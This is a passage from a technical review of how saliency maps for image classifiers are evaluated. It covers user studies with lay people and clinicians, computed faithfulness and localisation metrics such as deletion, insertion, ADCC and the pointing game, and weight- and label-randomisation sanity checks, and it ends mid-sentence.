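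An example from Nguyen and colleagues suggests why similar photographs helped on ImageNet. The classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". A heatmap marking the bird looks reasonable for either species, but photographs of real lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. With dogs, the similar photographs often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one, which made the wrong label more believable.

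In these tests, two-thirds of the labels were wrong. The researchers also estimated how people would do on a natural mix of photographs, where most labels are correct. On ImageNet, a program that accepted any label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%.

The extra four points probably come mostly from easy photographs with correct labels, which make up most of ImageNet. Grad-CAM raised acceptance of these photographs' labels from 92% to 98%. Accepting more correct labels is useful, but it is not the same as detecting more errors.

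On dog images, the confidence cut-off was right 81.1% of the time. People shown heatmaps did worse, but so did people shown only the confidence score, so the heatmaps can't be the only cause. People shown similar photographs did best, at 82.9%, even though they rejected only a third of the wrong labels. When most labels are correct, an explanation that encourages people to agree with the model can raise their accuracy while making the model's mistakes harder to notice.

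The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time. Lay people also did better with the photographs, but 11 experts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Like the *HIVE* team, Nguyen and colleagues found little connection between localisation scores and people's decisions. The correlations with accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues used only photographs with correct labels, so they tested whether people accept correct answers but not whether they catch wrong ones.

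### A map that gives away the answer

These failures could come from the attribution methods or from heatmaps in general. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to separate these causes with an *oracle*, a map that the experimenters draw from the known answer instead of computing it from the network. If people do well with the oracle but badly with real maps, better attribution methods might help. If they also do badly with the oracle, a better method won't be enough.

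The researchers trained one network to detect buses and trains, and another on deliberately mislabelled photographs so that it responded to cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants, who all had some experience with machine learning, studied 32 examples of the networks' outputs. They then chose which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new photographs.

If a network predicted a bus or train, the oracle marked a vehicle on that network's map, or an arbitrary rectangle if there was no vehicle. If the network predicted neither, the oracle marked some other object. If both networks gave the same answer, the oracle gave the more confident one a brighter map. The difference between the two maps always indicated the right choice.

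The table shows the percentage of correct choices. People without maps scored 67.8%.

| | Maps with the examples only | Maps with the examples and the test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these scores differed significantly from 67.8% after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But they had only 43 participants for seven groups, and each score has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit.

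The oracle result is informative despite the small groups. Anyone who understood the rules could have scored 100% with the maps in view, but the average was 75.6%, and the top of its margin of error was about 85%. People often failed to read the answer from the maps. One participant who had studied the oracle's maps concluded that a network was looking for "long horizontal smears". A short lesson in reading the maps might have helped, but real maps don't follow rules this simple.

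The oracle did help people describe the networks. About 42% of those who saw it mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 17% of people without maps and 13% of people with real maps. As in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, having more to say about a network didn't lead to clearly better decisions.

In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the first network's answer. Again, no kind of map made a significant difference. But maps may have distracted people from the simple pattern that blurring didn't change the answer when the network had found no bus or train. Five of about six people without maps noticed this, compared with about one in eight of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

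### Doctors and wrong advice

Lay people who can't name a dog breed have little to check a label against, but a wrong suggestion can sway even doctors, who have their own expertise. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists deliberately wrong AI ratings for 12 of 40 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

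Explanations don't reliably help people notice a model's mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that showed explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

To find out what a map adds to an AI's answer, researchers have to compare how people perform with both and with the answer alone. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did this with 623 lay people, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The table shows how much AI advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

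| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Grad-CAM changed the effect of the advice by less than a point in either direction. The written explanations from a language model were far more persuasive, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice from the AI hardly affected their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. The researchers attribute this to the doctors' expertise, but without help the doctors' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Grad-CAM made the doctors significantly more confident, while the AI's answer alone did not, but they were no more accurate with Grad-CAM than with the answer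 alone.

A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that a heatmap boosted confidence "because I can see what it saw", but that confidence is justified only if the map accurately shows what the model relied on.

A trial with 35 neurosurgeons found a similarly small effect on accuracy. According to the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. When the explanations led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

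The clearest evidence that saliency maps can help experts catch a model's errors comes from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, cited in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025). Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

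*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM maps raised three radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%. But the radiologists always read each scan first without the map and then with it, so the second look may account for some of the improvement.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 125 clinicians checked head scans for bleeding. Rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice, and annotations on the scans made clinicians reject correct advice less often. These annotations may not have been saliency maps. The balance of harm also depends on how often the AI is right. Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic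 Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026) reports that the AI was right 80% of the time, so clinicians had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice.

Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) describes a study that compared four explanation methods with pathologists' annotations of tissue images. Grad-CAM++ matched the annotations best, with an overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers didn't test whether pathologists caught more errors with the maps.

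### Do maps look worse when the model is wrong?

A map can warn a viewer only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 AI suggestions, 70% of which were correct. They saw 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained.

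Averaged over all cases, the four conditions didn't differ significantly, but saliency maps helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the model's suggestion was wrong, a poorly rated map helped people notice the error, while a highly rated map misled them. When the suggestion was correct, a poorly rated map discouraged people from accepting it. In the cases where the map's rating didn't match the suggestion's correctness, saliency maps made people 4.9 points less accurate than no explanation did.

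Participants ranked written explanations first of the four conditions and saliency maps last, below no explanation. But when the AI was wrong, people with written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than people with saliency maps. As Kayser and colleagues point out, people probably overestimated the model when they saw written explanations. All four conditions used the same classifier, but participants thought it was 17% less accurate with saliency maps than with written explanations.

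Saliency maps would therefore help most if they usually looked bad when the model was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked this without human readers. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. The researchers scored every map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest.

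For the convolutional network, they then measured how often a correct finding it reported had a more chest-centred Grad-CAM map than a wrong one. A score unrelated to correctness would give 50%. The map score gave 48% at the training hospital, 49% at the second American hospital and 62% in Vietnam. A score based on the network's own confidence gave 65%, 61% and 69%.

Checking whether a map stays on the chest is a crude test, and a radiologist might notice that the map marks the wrong part of a lung. But Jin and colleagues used a finer test, comparing maps with annotated brain-tumour features, and it didn't clearly separate correct from incorrect predictions either.

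Chapagai and colleagues also calculated the effect of using the scores to discard half of the convolutional network's reported findings. In Vietnam, 56.6% of its reported findings were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps lowered it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, choosing by the maps raised the share of false findings slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

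## What can stand in for a missing ground-truth explanation?

When there is no ground-truth explanation, computed metrics of faithfulness and plausibility compare a saliency map with a box around the object, a record of where people looked, a cue planted in the training data, or the change in the network's output when the photograph is altered. Each substitute relies on an assumption about what the network uses, which can be wrong.

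### Deletion and insertion

To compute the deletion metric, a program removes pixels in the map's order, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the class probability after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly. The insertion metric starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define both scores as averages over all N pixels, where p is the class probability:

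Deletion = (1/N) Σₖ p(photograph without its top k pixels)

Insertion = (1/N) Σₖ p(blank image with the top k pixels restored)

A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good.

Suppose a version of the snow classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.1 for a blank image. Visible snow adds 0.6, the animal's muzzle and body add 0.1 each, and the sky adds nothing. Map A ranks the regions snow, muzzle, body, sky. Map B ranks them muzzle, body, snow, sky. The table shows the probability after each step.

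| | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.825 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.575 |

Map A scores better on both deletion and insertion, although most people would find map B more plausible. These metrics are attractive mainly because their scores depend on the network's behaviour, not on what people expect to see.

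The main objection is that the program must fill in the removed pixels, which produces an image unlike any the network saw in training. If the probability falls when a grey patch replaces a dog's head, the cause may be the missing head or the strange patch. The choice of filling can also affect the score. The snow classifier responded to light backgrounds, so painting the dog white might add "snow" and raise the wolf probability. Schinagl and colleagues averaged their scores over three fillings (black, grey and a blurred copy of the photograph), which makes the result depend less on any one of them, but all three are artificial.

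Another remedy is to retrain the network on photographs with the pixels already removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. However, Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* questions whether the score still applies to the original model. The retrained network may have learned to use different evidence.

A map can also score well by exploiting the network's weaknesses. Schinagl and colleagues trained a second network to draw maps that optimise deletion and insertion scores. They warn that if it ranked individual pixels, it could learn fine patterns that disrupt the classifier without being evidence for the class, so they made it rank the squares of a grid during training and penalised isolated bright spots. On one classifier, its maps scored 0.138 for deletion and 0.611 for insertion, compared with 0.286 and 0.498 for Grad-CAM. The new maps may well be more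 faithful, but a method trained on a metric needs testing on other metrics, and Schinagl and colleagues report gains on those too.

Deletion and insertion can also disagree. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared a version of their method that uses one network layer with a version that combines two, on 180 brain scans. The two-layer version had a slightly better insertion score (0.847 against 0.845) but a clearly worse deletion score (0.510 against 0.453). They suggest that because its maps are finely structured, the deletion test removes scattered pixels, which damages a scan less coherently than removing one solid blob. That explanation is reasonable, but it also excuses a poor result for their own method. If it is right, the deletion score partly measures the shape of a map.

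In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) found related problems when they reviewed the procedure for networks that identify voices. Under some conditions, different maps received indistinguishable scores, and factors unrelated to the maps' quality affected the results.

### Trivial maps that fool average drop

Average drop, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for Grad-CAM++, needs only one altered copy of each photograph. A program multiplies the photograph by its saliency map, so that regions bright in the map stay visible and dark ones turn black. It then measures how far the network's confidence falls, as a percentage of the original, and counts any rise as zero. Average increase, a companion metric, is the percentage of photographs for which confidence rises.

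Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect average drop, because it leaves the photograph unchanged. An existing metric, ADCC, tries to prevent this by combining average drop with complexity and coherency. Complexity is the map's average value, so a map of ones gets the worst possible complexity. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map made from the masked photograph. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − average drop.

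Domeniconi and colleagues got around ADCC with a map they call HalfCAM. It has the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map roughly halves its brightness, and a network can often still recognise the object. Suppose confidence falls by 10%, and the program returns the same map for the darkened photograph, so that coherency is 1. Then

ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) ≈ 0.73

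on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though the map contains no information about the network.

In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real attribution methods. HalfCAM scored low on another metric, ROAD, as did two other trivial maps, one of random values and one of almost all ones. ROAD measures the network's confidence after removing the highest-ranked 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of pixels, does the same for the lowest-ranked pixels, and averages the difference between the two. It fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels so that they look less artificial. HalfCAM gives nearly all pixels the same rank, so neither order of removal should lower the network's confidence much more than the other.

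Domeniconi and colleagues then replaced average drop with ROAD inside ADCC to create ARCC. ARCC also gave the trivial maps low scores but, unlike ROAD, it depends on the map's values as well as their order. When they raised a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. This sensitivity is an advantage if a region's brightness is meant to show how much it matters, but a drawback if only the ranking counts.

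Researchers have not settled whether to keep the older metrics. In 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues declined to report average drop or average increase, citing a flaw in both that a 2024 paper on another attribution method, Opti-CAM, had identified. They did not test the flaw themselves. The HalfCAM experiment provides more direct evidence, but only against average drop. Schinagl and colleagues still reported both metrics that year.

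### Occlusion and small changes to the photograph

Selvaraju and colleagues checked their Grad-CAM maps against occlusion maps, which take far more computation because the network has to run again for every covered patch.

Occlusion assumes that the effect of covering part of an image shows how important that part is. This fails when the network has redundant evidence. In the made-up bird example, covering either the head or the wing lowered network A's confidence only from 95% to 90%. If covering a branch lowered it to 85%, the occlusion map would rank the branch above both parts of the bird, although covering the head and wing together would lower confidence to 5%. The result also depends on the size and colour of the covering patch, and a covered photograph is as unfamiliar to the network as one with deleted pixels.

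Other metrics test whether a map stays the same when the photograph barely changes. A program adds many small disturbances δ to a photograph x, makes a new map M each time, and reports the largest relative change:

Sensitivity = max ‖M(x + δ) − M(x)‖ / ‖M(x)‖

The bars stand for the overall size of a map, computed as the square root of the sum of its squared values. A low score means a stable map. This assumes that the network treats nearly identical photographs nearly the same way. But Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients can swing sharply between photographs that look the same, so a map that shows those swings accurately gets a bad score.

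Tan tries to avoid this by checking whether the map changes when the network's confidence does. For each photograph, a program hides random segments 5,000 times and records how much the network's confidence and the map change. It then calculates how strongly each segment affects the confidence and the map. The score is the rank correlation between these two sets of effects, and random maps should score zero on average.

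Most methods scored above 0.6 on handwritten digits, but scores were lower on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide. The best method there, DeepLift, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference image, scored 0.351. Grad-CAM scored 0.052, and layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 on digits to −0.012. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may partly explain its low score on such small photographs. Tan also acknowledges that hiding whole segments creates unfamiliar images, so the low scores may partly reflect how the network and the attribution methods behave on such images.

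### Object boxes

In the pointing game, a common localisation metric, a program finds the brightest point of the map and counts a hit if that point falls on the object. The score is the number of hits divided by the total of hits and misses.

The energy-based version measures the share of the whole map's value that falls inside the box. Larger boxes tend to contain a larger share, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also divide that share by the fraction of the image that the box covers, and call the result lift. If 60% of a map's value falls in a box that covers 20% of the photograph, the lift is 3. A uniform map has a lift of 1. The boxes in their everyday photographs covered 44.4% of the image on average, and for a box of that size the lift can't exceed 2.25, even if all of the map's value falls inside it.

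The pointing game also gives coarse maps unfairly low scores when objects are small. Bilinear enlargement puts the peak at the centre of a grid cell, and a small object can lie between two centres. In the brain scans, pituitary tumours covered an average of 0.9 cells of the network's final 8-by-8 grid, while meningiomas covered about three. Grad-CAM's peak hit the tumour in only 1.3% of the pituitary scans, compared with 46.9% of the meningioma scans.

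A more basic problem arises when the classifier uses evidence outside the box. An accurate map of the snow classifier, for example, would fail the pointing game almost every time. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues may have found a natural example in gliomas, a type of brain tumour that spreads into the surrounding tissue. Gliomas and meningiomas covered similar numbers of grid cells, but their method's median lift was only 1.73 for gliomas, against 4.20 for meningiomas. They suggest that the classifier may use swelling around the glioma, which the annotation leaves out. In that case, lift couldn't distinguish a faithful map from an unfaithful one that marked the wrong tissue, because both would score low.

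Localisation and faithfulness metrics can also rank methods differently. On the brain scans, Grad-CAM++ scored better than Grad-CAM on the pointing game (23.6% against 19.9%) and lift (1.76 against 1.65), while Grad-CAM scored better on deletion (0.465 against 0.515) and insertion (0.823 against 0.766).

### The choice of threshold

Another common localisation metric is overlap, the area shared by the object and the marked region divided by the total area they cover. It depends on the threshold, as the comparison of Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ showed. Aksoy (2025) measured how much the choice of threshold matters across more methods in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Aksoy trained a network to recognise melanoma and compared maps from seven attribution methods with hand-drawn outlines of 500 skin lesions. The table shows the average overlap for four of the methods. XRAI scores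 whole regions of an image, and the Integrated Gradients maps were smoothed with SmoothGrad.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

LIME moves from fourth place at a threshold of 0.3 to first at 0.7. Its score never changes, because its patches are either fully marked or unmarked, while the other maps shrink as the threshold rises. A researcher could therefore make LIME look better or worse than Grad-CAM just by choosing a threshold.

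The single-threshold scores of plain Integrated Gradients differed from its area score by more than 200 percentage points. Aksoy also cites this figure as evidence of how much thresholds can alter rankings, but the method ranked last of the seven at all three thresholds.

Aksoy computes the overlap at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve. This prevents anyone from picking a favourable threshold, but the result still depends on how each method spreads its values between 0 and 1. For example, raising a map to the power 1/8 would change its area score without changing which pixels it ranks highest. Because the thresholds span a range of only 0.9, LIME's constant overlap of 0.157 becomes an area of 0.141.

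Grad-CAM's rank also varied with lesion size, which an average over all lesions doesn't show. Its area score was 0.046 for small lesions, the second-worst of the seven methods, and 0.171 for large ones, the third-best.

### Where people look

Eye movements can serve as a reference that doesn't require a bounding box. An eye tracker records where people look as they do the network's task, and a program blurs those points into a heatmap. A saliency map's similarity to this heatmap measures its plausibility. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also tested whether the human heatmaps could be faithful, by scoring them with deletion and insertion as if an attribution method had produced them.

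For image classification, Liu and colleagues used 144 ImageNet photographs and two networks. Some of the human maps came from people naming the object as quickly as possible, and others from people explaining why a label fitted. Both kinds were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps, although the explanation maps were more faithful than the naming maps. Liu and colleagues suggest that people name an object from just enough evidence but look at more of the object when they have to explain.

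The results were different for object detection, in which a network has to find and label every object in a scene. Two groups, of 49 and 27 people, each searched 160 street scenes for vehicles. The human maps scored higher than the computed ones on insertion in most cases. They also scored higher on deletion for one detector, YOLOv5s, but two of the computed methods appeared to do better for the other, Faster R-CNN. The researchers distrust that last result because the computed maps were fragmented, which can distort deletion scores.

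The people knew nothing about how the detectors worked, so Liu and colleagues infer that people and detectors may use similar information that the computed maps fail to capture. A less interesting possibility is that people searching for vehicles look at vehicles, and a smooth patch over each vehicle would restore much of it early in the insertion test. A map of plain blobs over the detected objects would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study did not include one.

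A saliency map's similarity to human attention is a poor guide to whether the map is faithful. Across the computed detection maps, this similarity correlated only weakly with insertion scores (0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN) and did not correlate significantly with deletion scores.

Liu and colleagues also built a method with eight adjustable numbers and tuned it to imitate the human maps. The tuning made classification maps more plausible but usually slightly less faithful. It made detection maps more plausible and improved nearly all their faithfulness scores. Human attention may therefore be a reasonable guide for tasks like finding vehicles, but the classification results show that it may not suit other tasks.

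### Planted cues and mosaics

Researchers can know in advance what a saliency map should highlight if they control which cue predicts the label. They plant the cue in the training images, train a network, and check that it relies on the cue, for example by making the cue uninformative and seeing whether accuracy falls. Clark and colleagues' watermark networks passed this check.

Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the object itself could help a network identify the class. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The pixels of the shape served as the ground-truth explanation for each image.

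The researchers used this key to test the metrics. They made maps with ten attribution methods, including Guided Grad-CAM, measured how closely each map matched the key, and checked which metrics gave high scores to the maps that matched best. ARCC agreed most closely with the key, and average drop agreed least. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and average drop again came last.

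Even this answer key is approximate. A network could tell a square from a circle by its corners, and a map that marked only the corners would lose points for leaving out the rest of the square. ARCC may also have had an advantage, because many of the shapes were small and its complexity term favours maps that mark little. Most importantly, the key applies only to networks trained on these artificial images. Networks trained on ordinary photographs can combine many cues, so a metric that works when a single shape matters may work less well for them.

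Mosaics provide a rougher substitute for ground truth in ordinary networks. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) joined four photographs into a square, for example two of tabby cats and two of sports cars. They made a map for "tabby" and measured what share of its positive values fell on the two cat photographs. A map unrelated to the class would score about 0.5. Positive values anywhere in a cat photograph count towards the score, so a faithful map isn't penalised if the network recognises the animal by its background, unless the other photographs contain the same background.

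Fresz and colleagues also checked whether the attribution methods ranked in the same order on different mosaics. For the network ResNet-50, agreement was 0.88 on cats and cars and 0.71 across all ImageNet classes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the smaller VGG-11, agreement stayed below 0.6, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another. Scores were much lower for two similar breeds of mountain dog. If the network can't tell the breeds apart, a faithful map may mark both.

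Fresz and colleagues point out that a map could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel in the right photograph. The test can therefore detect a map that marks the car when it is supposed to explain the network's output for "cat", but it can't show whether the network used the cat's ears, its fur or the sofa behind it.

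## Can a readable map misreport the model?

A randomisation test checks whether a saliency map depends on the network's training at all. Unlike every substitute for a ground-truth explanation, it doesn't rely on a guess about what the network uses. Researchers randomise the network's learned weights, make the map again and compare it with the original. If the map barely changes, it can't contain much information about what the network had learned.

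### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues damaged networks in two ways. One was the weight test, which left Guided Backpropagation's map of a bird almost unchanged. They scrambled the weights layer by layer, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working down towards the photograph. In another version of this test, they scrambled only one layer.

For the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Large networks can memorise arbitrary labels, so the new networks were more than 95% accurate on the training images but no better than guessing on new ones. Such a network learns no connection between the shape of a 0 and the label "0". The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If maps of CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained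 on randomly assigned diagnoses, they couldn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass these tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. In the weight test, they found no change in the guided methods' maps, however much of the network they scrambled. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps did change, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

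Guided Grad-CAM's failure is puzzling because the method multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map that did change when the network was scrambled. A likely reason is that the region highlighted by the scrambled network's Grad-CAM map still covered much of the object. The product would then still show the object's outline, since all the fine lines come from Guided Backpropagation.

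### How similar is too similar?

The researchers compared maps by eye and with four measures:

- the rank correlation of the pixels' absolute values
- the rank correlation of their signed values
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches
- the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps.

Rank correlation and visual inspection can disagree. For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, yet the bird in the photograph remained visible in the maps. The absolute values still followed the bird's shape, but the signs had become unrelated to the original ones, so a viewer who sees only brightness would miss the change.

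Grad-CAM's result also depends on the measure. On ImageNet photographs, its structural similarity stayed high, close to that of the two guided methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps have large dark areas, which match each other whatever the network has learned. Still, the high similarity makes the difference between Grad-CAM and the guided methods less clear than "pass" and "fail" suggest.

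*Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) sets a pass mark, which Adebayo and colleagues did not. It counts a map as changed if its structural similarity to the original is below 0.99, a threshold based on data about how similar images look to people. The test is very lenient, because a map can fall below 0.99 and still mark the same parts of the photograph.

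### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without any network or training, so it can't explain a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar. The most similar maps came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had also changed least in the randomisation tests.

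Part of the resemblance between a saliency map and the input image comes from convolution itself. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3-by-3 filter followed by a ReLU, where the score is the sum of the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a flat area, neighbouring units are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. Near an edge, only some are active, so the gradient is different. The edge therefore shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

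This applies to plain gradients too, so passing the test doesn't mean that a map is free of edges. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that when the network was scrambled, SmoothGrad's map of the bird resembled the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

### Why the guided rule redraws the photograph

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why Guided Backpropagation is so much worse affected. In a made-up example of the mechanism, four filters respond to a patch of one bright and one dark pixel, written as (1, 0), and each filter outputs 1. The class score adds two of the outputs and subtracts the other two. The table shows what each filter sends back to the two pixels.

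| Filter | Weight in the class score | Plain gradient | Guided rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | blocked |
| (1, −1) | +1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | blocked |
| Sum | | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

The guided sum, (2, 0), is a brighter copy of the patch. A filter is active only if it partly matches the patch, so all active filters share the component that matches, while their other components tend to cancel. In the plain gradient, the shared component also cancels, because positive and negative weights are equally common. The guided rule blocks the negative weights, so the shared component remains. The guided sum would still be (2, 0) if all four weights changed sign, as they might for another class.

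Nie and colleagues proved a general version of this for a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. If the network has enough filters, its Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the photograph, whichever class the user chooses, while its plain gradient is random noise.

The small size of the filters also matters, because a few hundred random filters are enough to reproduce a small patch. In a network without convolution, every unit takes in the whole photograph, and reproducing it requires far more units. On a photograph shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

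Training changes which patches remain in the map. Many first-layer filters come to respond to edges, so patches without edges tend to disappear, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues loaded a trained VGG-16's weights up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. The maps lost more background as the number of trained convolutional layers grew, but training the fully connected layers, which turn visual patterns into class scores, made almost no difference.

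The researchers then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. Someone using Guided Backpropagation to investigate the mistake would have seen a clear drawing of a panda both times.

### Tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

Nie and colleagues' experiments suggest that Guided Backpropagation maps contain some information about a network's convolutional layers. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original test images made such information hard to detect. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a good map of a trained network should mark the digit, and a random network's map may mark it too. The two maps would then look alike even if the attribution method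 were sound. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, could cause the same problem.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image:

- *Half digits.* They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete.
- *Digits with added shapes.* They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
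- *Pairs of photographs.* They joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the same group of five classes, which included espresso, so the network could ignore the other photograph. Its accuracy was about 77%.

On all three tasks, both the Guided Backpropagation maps and the plain gradient maps differed clearly between trained and random networks. On the paired photographs, a random network's maps marked both, while the trained network's marked only the espresso.

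This disproves the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. It also means that a failure on photographs of single objects is weaker evidence against a method than it appears. But the experiments don't show that Guided Backpropagation is safe to use on such photographs. If a useless network and a good one produce nearly the same map of a husky, a viewer can't use the map to tell the networks apart, even if both maps are correct.

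The experiments also don't solve the problem with classes, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, not different classes in the same network. If the baboon is never relevant to a network's task, the network can learn to filter it out in its convolutional layers, and Guided Backpropagation would show the result. But a network trained to recognise both cats and dogs must keep information about both, so the guided map for "cat" can still include the dog. The evidence is also limited to example maps judged by eye, and they didn't test Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM.

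They still accept that a map should depend on the model, but they worry that with suitable images, the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

### Random noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic weakness. Structural similarity multiplies a term for average brightness by this one:

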